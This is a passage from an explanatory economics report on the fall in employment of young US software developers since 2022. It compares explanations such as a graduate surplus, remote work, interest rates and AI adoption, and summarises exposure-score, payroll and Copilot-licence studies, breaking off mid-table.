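Even with those gaps, the salary evidence makes it unlikely that a glut of graduates alone explains the weak market. If pay had been free to fall, a glut would have lowered pay and increased the number of juniors in work, but neither happened. If pay was rigid, which the team considers possible and other recent research supports, a glut would have left the number of young developers about the same, but it fell by a fifth. Companies must have wanted fewer young developers or preferred to hire other people.

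The pay data don't show why, because higher interest rates, over-hiring and the tax change would all reduce demand for juniors just as AI would. Steady pay isn't evidence against AI either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson's argument that automating an occupation's simpler tasks can cut the number of jobs while raising pay for the remaining workers, whereas automating its expert tasks can lower pay. A mixture of the two could leave average pay roughly unchanged.

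Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found a first job sooner, and they earned more if they went into occupations highly exposed to AI. This seems inconsistent with a surplus of people trained in those skills. However, the measure covers far more than programming, and the syllabuses end in 2017. The pay figures are also model estimates based on details such as job title, employer and location, so they could miss a cut in starting pay for the same job at the same company. The study also excludes graduates who found no job within three years.

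### Other people competing for the same jobs

Extra supply can reduce the number of young developers employed if the extra applicants are older and employers prefer them, because they take jobs that would have gone to people aged 22 to 25. The total number of engineers can then stay the same while the youngest group shrinks.

Laid-off engineers are the clearest example. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet announced about 33,000 layoffs worldwide in the winter of 2022–23. If a quarter of those laid off were software engineers in the US, that is about 8,000 people, or 7% of one year's computing graduates. A quarter of Quartz's total for technology layoffs would be more than a whole year's graduates. Most experienced engineers would look for senior posts first, so the number who competed with beginners was probably much smaller, but nobody has a good count. Their effect should also fade as they find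 work.

Bootcamps, which teach programming in a few months, also produce applicants. The NCES table counts only degrees from institutions in the federal student aid programmes, so it leaves out most bootcamp graduates, and no official statistic counts them. They may have suffered more from the slump than they contributed to it, since employers with plenty of computer science graduates to choose from have less reason to hire someone who took a short course.

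International student numbers rose just before and during the slump. Michigan Public reported that the number of international graduate students in all fields grew by about 50% over several years before it dropped in autumn 2025. In CRA's departments, students from abroad earned 14% of the computer science bachelor's degrees awarded in 2025. Those who find junior jobs in the US appear in the ADP records like anyone else, so they affect who gets the jobs more than how many young developers there are. The exception is a 26-year-old with a new master's degree who takes a job that a 22-year-old might have had. But national degree counts show little shift toward master's degrees up to 2022, with about 45 for every 100 bachelor's degrees in 2009–10 and 47 in 2021–22.

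Visa rules also limit how much this competition can have grown. Since the mid-2000s, Congress has capped new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, at 85,000 a year across all occupations for most private employers. Competition from new foreign graduates is now shrinking. Foreign graduate enrollment fell at nearly six in ten US colleges in autumn 2026, and foreign undergraduate enrollment fell at 45%, according to survey results in *Colleges report declines in international enrollment amid federal restrictions* (Spitalniak, 2026).

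Companies can also hire engineers abroad, which would reduce demand for juniors in the US and look the same as the effect of AI in the payroll data. No official US statistic counts the software jobs that companies have moved overseas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in AI-exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations that are hard to move abroad because people must be on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring can't explain those losses, but we can infer little from this about software, which people can write from anywhere. The tax rule in force from 2022 made foreign engineers less attractive by slowing the deduction for their salaries, but a company short of money might still have moved the work because the salaries were much lower.

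### Did the pandemic leave graduates less prepared?

The last supply-side explanation is that recent graduates may know less than earlier ones did. Schools and universities closed or taught online in 2020 and 2021, and test results got worse. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 15 to 19 when the pandemic began, so most were in secondary school or just starting university. If they know less, employers have to spend more on training them. In the earlier example of a junior who costs $70,000 before becoming productive, the hire was worth about $6,200 at an interest rate of 2%. An extra $7,000 of training would make that hire unprofitable, even without a rise in interest rates or any effect from AI.

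To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations by the share of their workers who have degrees. In occupations where fewer than 30% do, the gap they had found extends to workers up to the age of 30. Poor university teaching can't explain a gap in jobs that rarely require a degree, though disrupted schooling might still play some part. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell at all levels of AI exposure, and exposure made less difference. Worse schooling or a general surplus of graduates could explain that result at least as well as AI could. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation also cuts the estimated gap by about half.

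There is little direct evidence about computing graduates in particular. In CRA's 2025 survey, the typical public university department had about 41 bachelor's students for every tenure-track professor, compared with 23 at private universities. Having so many students per professor may have hurt teaching, but the survey doesn't measure what students learned. Weaker preparation should also have lowered starting salaries, unless employers preferred to leave jobs unfilled, but the ADP data show no sign of this effect.

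## Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment among young people comes from comparing occupations where AI could do much of the work with occupations where it could do little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026 the number of 22 to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. But about half of the gap disappears when they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. The gap is also almost the same size without computer jobs, so it is weaker evidence about software than headlines suggest.

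### How researchers score exposure

Most studies use an exposure score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They gave GPT-4 the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation and asked whether generative AI could at least halve the time each one takes. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and half if extra software would also be needed. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5.

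Crane and Soto note that GPT-4's answers largely matched those of human raters. But GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and contained almost nothing about modern chatbots, so the scores depend heavily on how the researchers described AI in their instructions.

Anthropic publishes an alternative based on actual use. Its Claude model matches users' conversations to the O*NET tasks they most resemble. In the first release, in February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of conversations, nearly all of them about programming, although these occupations employ only 3.4% of US workers. That release left out business customers. The results also reflect who chooses Claude, since another study cited by Crane and Soto found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts were about programming.

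Crane and Soto compared the most exposed fifth of US employment under each score and found that the two groups shared only about half their jobs. Studies of office work in general can therefore reach different results depending on the score they use, as the Swedish researchers did. The choice hardly matters for software, because more than 98% of coding jobs fall in the most exposed fifth under either score.

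With either score, the comparison works only if the two groups of jobs would have followed parallel trends without AI, but the jobs have little in common. In the Stanford data, the most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and chief executives, and the least exposed fifth includes freight handlers, cleaners and home health aides. The scores also give every software developer the same value, so this method cannot compare more and less exposed jobs within software.

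### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

About half of this 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so employment in the more exposed jobs did not fall by 19%. The comparison can also count the same person twice. If two groups would each have had 100 workers, but ten graduates who would have become developers take warehouse jobs instead, the groups have 90 and 110 workers. That is an 18% shortfall, although total employment is unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations, but that finding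 does not cover graduates who took a less exposed job from the start.

Something like this may have happened. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of young workers in November 2022, so their 11% decline reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in the other jobs added back about 4%, so the total fell by 1.9%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. This is evidence against any cause that would have hurt exposed occupations at every age, such as a collapse in demand for what they produce. It is still consistent with a general hiring freeze, which also shows up first among the youngest workers.

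The team also compared the change in young workers' employment across 608 occupations, grouped into fifths by exposure to AI. The change was 17.9 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, and 14.5 points worse in the second most exposed fifth. The other two fifths were about level with the least exposed. The gap is therefore confined to roughly the most exposed 40% of occupations and doesn't grow steadily with exposure.

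### Automating and complementary use

Anthropic also classifies uses of Claude as automating or complementary. In automating use, people hand over a whole task, or paste in error messages until the code works. In complementary use, they learn something, check their own work or improve a draft in several rounds.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automating use, complementary use and total use in one regression. Employment growth among 22 to 25-year-olds was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 50. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Later releases of Anthropic's data gave similar results.

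The team considers this its most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or remote work would hit automatable jobs in particular. But employers under financial pressure may find it easiest to cut or send abroad the routine, well-specified work that people also give to chatbots. That would fit Zens and colleagues' result for jobs that are easy to move abroad. The regression also does not control for education.

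The categories are a rough guide to software. Claude assigns them, and it counts debugging with repeated error messages as automation. But a junior engineer who debugs this way may get more done, which could make them more worth hiring.

The gap was also widest in the states with the highest Claude use per worker, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. However, states with many technology firms probably use Claude more and were also more vulnerable to the end of the hiring boom.

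### What happens when the team adds controls

The table shows the gap in young workers' employment between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, under different controls. A control lets researchers compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to use firms present since 2018, because they can see what happened at these firms before the pandemic.

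| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.193 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.174 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.173 | −0.171 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −0.152 | −0.185 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −0.080 | −0.051 |

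Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference, but the control relies on Zens and colleagues' measure, which may be a poor guide to software after 2021.

Education makes the largest difference. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap to 9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. With all three controls, the gap is 8.0 points and not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 19 points worse to 3 points better, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with the full original gap.

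Whether to control for education depends on why it matters. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling or too many people with degrees, may have hurt all young graduates. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, so the simple comparison would count that harm as an effect of AI, and 9 points would be the better estimate. But AI may be good at what universities teach, such as applying documented rules and methods. A high share of graduates would then be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable, and controlling for education would remove some of AI's effect, so 18 points would be closer.

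Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They tested the second idea by having an OpenAI model rate how much each of ADP's 7,514 job titles relies on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge. But that pattern is also no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, so it can't show which reading is right.

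In software, the data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education. The least exposed fifth of occupations, which includes cleaners and freight handlers, has none with more than 35% graduates, so none is a close educational match for developers. The regression has to rely on indirect comparisons, such as receptionists with cleaners, and developers with moderately exposed graduates like schoolteachers. But schools don't depend on venture capital and had no hiring boom like the one in software, so teachers are a poor guide to how many developers firms would have hired without AI.

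Comparing jobs within the same firm also shrinks the gap. With controls for anything that affects a whole company, employment of young workers fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11% in the second most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed. If firms are selected by the same rules as in the first version of the study, from August 2025, the decline in the most exposed fifth is about 5% and no longer statistically significant, compared with about 11% in that version. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, where the evidence within firms is now weakest.

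### The pandemic boom and what came after

Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI was already moving differently before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the rise, and by November 2022 relative employment was roughly back at its 2018–19 level. The other 17 points took it below that level, which is why the team thinks the fall reflects more than the end of the boom.

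In the same figures, exposed jobs lost ground no faster on average after ChatGPT's release than before it, which is a reason not to date the problem to ChatGPT. The relative fall was 13 points in the roughly 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months from then to June 2026, or 0.40 a month. These averages are consistent with one slow-moving cause for the whole decline, but also with AI taking effect just as the pandemic correction ran out.

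The calculation also applies poorly to software. Lockdowns probably explain much of a relative peak in mid-2020, because cleaners and warehouse staff lost work while office staff could work from home. Software's boom came later, with job adverts peaking in spring 2022. Exposed jobs as a group may have been back to normal by November 2022 while software firms still had far more staff than they wanted.

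### Does the gap appear outside ADP's records?

The American Community Survey's gap for 2022 to 2024 is 2.2 points, against 13.2 in ADP, and is within the margin of error of zero. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as ADP does, barely changes the gap. The Census Bureau changed how it weighted the 2024 responses and advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's.

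Professional, information and financial services, where the two sources nearly agree, employ 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but 22% in the survey. This difference explains little of the overall disagreement, because giving ADP's sectors the survey's weights would shrink the ADP gap by only about 2 points, on a rough calculation. A bigger reason is that in the survey, young workers in education, health and public administration do much better in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones.

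Even in professional, information and financial services, the survey's 21-point gap is imprecise, with a margin of error from 7 to 35 points. In both sources, more than half of the gap in these sectors comes from growth in the least exposed jobs. In the survey, young employment grew by 13% in those jobs and fell by 8% in the most exposed ones.

### Removing the computer jobs

The slump in technology does not seem to explain the whole pattern, because most of the gap remains when technology workers are excluded. Among firms present since 2021, the gap went from 19.3 points to 19.0 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computer occupations, and to 16.6 when they dropped technology firms instead. Young customer service staff and office clerks also fell behind, which neither over-hiring of engineers nor the tax rule on software development explains.

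The exposure gap hardly changes when software is excluded from the data, which makes it harder to argue that the gap is just a technology slump. This also makes an effect of AI on junior developers more plausible, since programmers use AI more than almost anyone. But the result is mainly about other jobs, so it doesn't show why firms employ fewer young developers. AI could have caused the whole gap among clerks while interest rates and over-hiring caused most of the fall among developers.

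### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto's study looks at software more directly, comparing coders with other workers in the same industries rather than with cleaners. It covers coders of all ages, so it can't show what happened to juniors.

The method splits the growth in coding jobs into two parts:

growth in coders = growth of the industries that employ them + growth of coders relative to their colleagues

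For example, out of 100 coders, 60 might work for software firms and 40 for banks. Over a year, the software firms increase their other staff by 5% and the banks don't grow. If the number of coders had grown at the same rate as other staff, there would be 63 in software and 40 in banking, or 103 in total. If there are still 100, something has held back coders in particular. Crane and Soto leave coders out when they measure each industry's growth, so that a fall in coding jobs doesn't lower the benchmark.

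Growth in coding jobs slowed by 3.9 percentage points a year after November 2022, and by 3.2 points relative to other jobs in the same industries. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders therefore accounts for about a sixth of the slowdown. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth in coding jobs slowed by 6.2 points, and by 3.6 points relative to other jobs in those industries, so slower industry growth accounts for over two-fifths.

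A loss of about 3% a year for three years would turn 5.8 million coding jobs into about 5.3 million, roughly 500,000 fewer than if coding employment had kept up. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected will have found other work, and some may use their coding skills in jobs with different titles. AI can also raise demand for workers elsewhere, which the study doesn't measure.

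They ran the same test on the fifth of jobs with the least AI use and, in the main version, found no significant change after ChatGPT. When they made the group counted as coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. In the industries that employ many coders, coders were already losing ground to their colleagues before ChatGPT, by about 2.4% a year.

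To check the method, Crane and Soto applied it to occupations whose history is well known, using data from 1980 to 2012. The number of bank tellers stayed flat while banking grew, and the method correctly shows a large negative shock to tellers, whose work cash machines had partly replaced. With it, Crane and Soto attribute most of the collapse in the number of sewing machine operators to the decline of the textile industry.

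The check supports the conclusion that something affected an occupation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Data entry clerks also fell behind their colleagues, and Crane and Soto think this may be partly because companies moved the work abroad. The method would show the same kind of gap for AI, offshoring or anything else that affected only coders.

The method also assumes that an industry-wide shock changes the number of coders and their colleagues in the same proportion. Higher interest rates may affect them unequally. A bank that wants to save money can postpone a new app but keep its branches open, and so hire fewer engineers and the same number of tellers. Over-hiring causes the same problem if firms took on too many engineers in 2021 but not too many accountants. In either case, the method would count the loss as specific to coders, and a reader could mistake it for an effect of AI.

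The timing gives some support to both AI and higher interest rates as explanations. The gap between coders and their colleagues did not widen significantly until mid-2024, which fits an effect of AI because firms needed time to adopt it. But a formal search for break dates found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release and three months after the first rate rise. Crane and Soto suspect that the search merged the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI, and they note that their data are too noisy to support much more of a conclusion.

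### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the exposure studies. It argues that remote work hit the same occupations as AI, and that earlier studies attributed the effects of remote work to AI. Remote work can make beginners cost more and improve more slowly because they are harder to supervise and train from a distance, while experienced workers need less help.

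They measured each occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job adverts that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. Across 683 occupations, the ranking by remote work has a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by AI exposure. Software developers are near the top of both.

One study tracked the junior share of new hires in each occupation up to 2025, using 243 million hires from online profiles and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in that share when tested separately, but when both are included in the same regression, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI exposure loses most of its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same regression on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result.

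| Data | Exposure | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, by occupation and state | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Lambert and Schindler, within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| ADP records, 2025 | Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |
| | AI | −1.06 | −1.52 |

The figures show the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for each standard deviation increase in AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler's figures cover 2023 to 2025 combined.

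The two teams define "junior" differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer can be junior by Revelio's job levels but not by the Stanford team's age limit. The samples differ too, and neither team has shown which difference matters.

When two causes are this closely related, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately. That could exaggerate the effect of remote work, because adverts offering it record what employers did, while the AI score is an early model's estimate of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler tested this possibility with simulations and concluded that the errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result.

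They also looked at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. The junior share of hires and the share of adverts open to beginners later fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more at these firms than at similar firms that hadn't advertised them. This is better evidence than exposure scores, but firms that chose to offer remote work may have differed in other ways. The researchers couldn't run the same test for AI because there was no equally broad record of which firms had adopted it.

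Neither team's regression is very informative about software. Each can separate the effects of AI and remote work only through occupations that rank high on one and low on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but work on site, while family therapists and lawyers can work remotely and have relatively low AI exposure. Developers rank high on both, so the estimates for them depend on what happened in other occupations. Lambert and Schindler do cite some direct evidence that distance matters in software. Emanuel and colleagues found that female software engineers got more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and that younger ones gained the most. This makes it plausible that remote work has made junior engineers less attractive to hire, but it does not establish what share of the slump remote work explains.

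The timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation, because remote work spread in 2020 but companies hired software staff at record speed in 2021. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their recruitment only once remote work had become permanent. They reissued their paper in September 2026, after the Stanford reply, and still say it is premature to blame AI.

Some junior jobs may have been lost because of remote work and AI together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning, 2026), the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate pieces of routine work in a form that machines could read. If a manager already sends a junior engineer written instructions and gets finished code back, replacing the engineer with an AI tool changes little about how the team works. Remote work would then have made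 AI's effect larger.

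## Comparing firms that adopted coding assistants with firms that had not yet

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's licence records to identify those employers. They found that large firms with an early chance to buy Copilot later hired fewer technical staff than similar firms still waiting for the chance, and that the reduction was mainly among junior engineers in coding-heavy jobs. This is the best evidence so far that AI tools have reduced junior software hiring, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Other studies of firms that adopted AI found changes in junior employment ranging from a 9% fall to a 12% rise.

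### Why a plain comparison fails

The hiring boom distorts comparisons of Copilot buyers with other firms around ChatGPT's release, so buyers appear to lose jobs when measured by hires and gain them when measured by headcount. The same contradiction appears when Raymond and Dillon align firms by the month each bought Copilot. Technical hiring is 5.1% lower and technical headcount 1.8% higher after the purchase, but both trends began before it.

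Firms that bought Copilot were larger and had been growing their software engineering teams faster than firms that never bought it. In September 2022 the buyers had 10,754 employees on average, against 4,218 at the other firms. Their software engineering headcount had grown by 15.6% in the previous year, against 9.6%. To isolate Copilot's effect, researchers need some firms to buy it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

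### Contract reviews as an instrument

Every firm in the sample was already paying for GitHub's code management platform, which is not an AI tool. The contracts set regular dates, usually about a year apart, for the firm's purchasing team and GitHub's sales staff to review the account. A large company's lawyers, security staff and finance department all have to approve a new coding tool, and a scheduled review already brings those people together. In the years before Copilot, about 10% of firms added GitHub licences in an ordinary month, and about 40% did so in the two months around a review.

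Raymond and Dillon used each firm's next review date as it stood in December 2022, just before the date they give for Copilot's release to enterprises. Firms had not chosen their review dates with Copilot in mind. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an early and easy chance to buy it, while one with a review in November had to wait or get separate approval.

Economists call a variable like the review date an instrument because it changes how likely a firm is to adopt the tool and should affect hiring only through that adoption. A year after their reviews, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

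The method works only if firms did not speed up or delay their purchases because a review was coming, and they seem not to have. Among firms without Copilot, a steady rate of about 4% bought it in each month before the review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Firms with reviews early and late in the year had a similar mix of staff, industries and past hiring. The firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the calendar year and their review dates stayed there.

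### What happened to hiring

Twelve months after the review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% to a fall of less than 1%, so it only just excludes zero. Hiring started to drop about five months after the review, which is consistent with firms taking time to roll out the tool. Firms also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, but their adverts stayed open for as long as before, so they were hiring less because they wanted fewer people, not because they struggled to find them.

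That 7.6% is an average over all the firms that had a review, and for most of them the review made no difference. Some would have bought Copilot by then anyway and others didn't buy it at all. Compliers are the firms that bought because the review came round. Imagine 100 firms a year after their reviews and 100 similar firms still waiting. The first group has about 19 more Copilot customers. If those 19 account for the whole 7.6% gap, their own hiring must have fallen by much more:

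effect on compliers = effect on all reviewed firms / extra share of firms that bought = 7.6% / 0.193 ≈ 39%

Raymond and Dillon do this division in logarithms, which gives a 34% fall in monthly hiring. The fall is 29% in the quarterly data they use for most of their results. From their baseline of about 55 technical hires per firm per quarter, a 29% fall would leave about 39 hires.

The 95% confidence interval for the 29% fall runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. It is so wide because the calculation combines the uncertainty in two estimates and attributes the whole effect to a fifth of the firms. The evidence that hiring fell by 29% at firms that bought Copilot is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it fell a little at firms that had an early chance to buy it.

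Raymond and Dillon presented a more confident result in slides from July 2026. They estimated that hiring fell 36% among compliers, with an interval from 3% to 65%, and that hiring of junior software engineers fell 45%. The November paper uses almost the same firms, and its monthly estimate has barely changed, but its headline figure now comes from the quarterly data, where the interval includes zero.

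Separations, which include both resignations and layoffs, were 2.9% higher at firms that had adopted coding assistants. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower, which is also not significant but is about what the drop in hiring would produce. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical workforce.

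### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

To see who lost out, Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each technical job involved before Copilot. They used an AI model to score job descriptions from online profiles, with the job titles hidden, on the share of the work that consisted of writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. Software engineers scored highest at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers. Infrastructure, security, systems and design engineers scored between 5% and 19%.

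Hiring fell for junior coding jobs, not for junior jobs or coding jobs in general. A year after the review, junior hiring in the four coding-heavy roles had fallen about 16% further than in the other four, and the statistical evidence for this difference is much stronger than for the overall fall in hiring. Among compliers, hires of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hires of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers did not detectably fall. The share of junior technical recruits who started in a coding-heavy role dropped from 72% to 52%.

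This pattern is hard to explain with a budget cut. A firm short of money should also hire fewer juniors in less code-intensive roles, such as security engineering, but the estimates for juniors in all four of those roles are above zero, though individually noisy. There is also no clear sign that firms moved the work to India, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

"Junior" here covers the bottom two of the seven job levels that Revelio Labs assigns, from interns to early-career staff. Junior software engineers had earned their degrees 4.8 years earlier on average. The 40% therefore describes a wider group than the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP payroll records, and new graduates may have done better or worse.

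The finding that experienced engineers were unaffected also needs a qualification. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, firms hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers and about 9% fewer juniors from outside. The total number of experienced posts filled held up because firms gave more of them to people who already worked there, although the increase in internal moves isn't statistically significant on its own. An experienced engineer looking for a job at one of these companies may have faced much the same shortage as a beginner. The bar may also have been higher, since the experienced people hired had 1.3 more years since graduation on average.

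### Placebo tests and weak points

A review might coincide with a firm's annual budget, when managers reset hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by repeating the analysis with reviews that took place before Copilot went on sale. Those reviews had no effect on technical hiring or separations. They also checked accountant hiring, which a general freeze on office jobs would reduce. Nearly every firm in the sample employs accountants, and accountant hiring did not fall after a review. Letting firms of different sizes and industries follow their own trends barely changed the main estimates.

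The accountant test is more convincing than the test with earlier reviews, which could follow firms for only two quarters before Copilot arrived. The actual fall in hiring appears mostly in the third and fourth quarters, so that test would have missed anything that happens slowly after every review.

The comparison group also shrinks over time. Most contracts run for about a year, so most firms had already had their review by early 2024, and the twelve-month estimates depend on the minority whose reviews came later. If those firms had unusual contracts because they were unusual companies, the estimates could be too high or too low.

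The result may also not generalize. The firms are established multinationals, 47 years old on average, and start-ups may behave differently. The data count the firms' hires worldwide, not just in the United States. The study covers one tool and stops in June 2025, so it can't show the effect of coding agents. It also doesn't show what happened to the people these firms turned away, some of whom will have found work at smaller employers.

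It isn't obvious which result would suit Dillon's employer, Microsoft, since saving on salaries is a selling point but shutting out graduates is bad publicity. GitHub owns the licence and contract records, so other researchers can't easily check them.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Most researchers don't have licence records, so they have to infer adoption from other evidence. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job adverts. Using Revelio data on more than 280,000 US firms, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs.

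Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept rising. As in the Copilot study, adopters hired fewer juniors but did not push more of them out. The figures cover all occupations, not just software.

The 9% fall began in early 2023, when most of these firms had yet to advertise for an integrator, so AI systems built by integrators can't be its main cause. Either firms cut back because of what they expected AI to do, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, or firms of this type had some other reason to stop hiring juniors then. They tested whether interest rates were the reason, and found that junior jobs at adopters had not reacted more than others to past interest-rate surprises. They also allowed juniors and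 seniors in each industry to follow separate paths. Neither step rules out over-hiring that was particular to these firms and affected juniors most.

A second version of their analysis avoids the timing problem by counting quarters from each firm's own first integrator advert. It shows no gap in the eight quarters before the advert, a decline starting about two quarters after it, and junior employment 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence, though firms still choose when to advertise.

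Their method also counts a firm as a non-adopter if its staff use AI without an integrator, which they call "silent" adoption. Counting these firms as non-adopters would normally make an effect look smaller than it is.

### Denmark: no effect, then an effect in small firms

The first Danish results pointed the other way. Researchers linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours, then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. The 2025 version used data through June 2024, and a March 2026 version extended this to two years after ChatGPT's release, when most employers in exposed occupations had some chatbot initiative. The later version found effects on pay and hours close to zero and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

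These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. If a firm like the average one in the Copilot study, with about 8,300 employees, cut technical hiring by 29% for a year, it would have about 60 fewer employees. That is 7% of its technical staff but only 0.7% of its whole workforce, so a measure of total hours could easily miss a large cut in junior engineering jobs. Data on the pay and hours of people already in work also leave out graduates whom nobody hired.

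A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find an effect. It used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and monthly wage records to follow them. The study measured how far each firm's employment fell short of the path it was already on, then compared the shortfalls of adopters and non-adopters. Adopters were 6% behind after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. They recruited less but did not lay off more people. The shortfall was 25% in AI-exposed occupations and 7% in others.

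The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Raymond and Dillon found their effect in firms many times that size, so the two studies agree on how firms adjust but disagree on which firms do. The Danish method projects earlier growth forward, which is a weakness if small adopters grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, because few firms could have sustained that pace with or without AI. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to adoption.

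### Firms that spend the most on AI

The Ramp study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), reaches the most optimistic result. It matches payments to AI companies with Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 US firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which screens out one-off experiments. The study ranks adopters by their AI spending per employee over those three months.

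Over the first 24 months, headcount at the third of adopters that spent the most on AI rose by 10.2%, and entry-level headcount by 12%, relative to firms that would later spend as heavily but had not started yet. The other two thirds showed no detectable change.

Comparing adopters with later adopters removes some of the differences between firms that want AI and firms that don't, but it doesn't explain why one firm starts in 2023 and another in 2025. A start-up that has just raised money will probably buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months, and the hiring would then look like an effect of AI. The gains were strongest in the information sector, where venture-funded software companies are common. Kharazian and colleagues call their adopters "highly selected" and say they were growing faster before they adopted.

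A firm can also add employees while cutting back on freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's payment data to study firms that had relied on freelancers from online marketplaces. After ChatGPT's release, these firms took up AI more heavily and spent less on freelancers, adding about three cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut. Some beginners start out with such freelance jobs, and losing them would hardly affect a firm's headcount.

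### Why the studies disagree

The three American studies all take their employment figures from Revelio, so their disagreement must come mainly from which firms they cover, how they define adoption and what they compare adopters with.

| Study | What counts as adopting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying at least one Copilot licence | Firms still waiting for a contract review | Junior software hires down about 40% among compliers |
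| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for a GenAI integrator | Firms that never did | Junior employment down about 9% |
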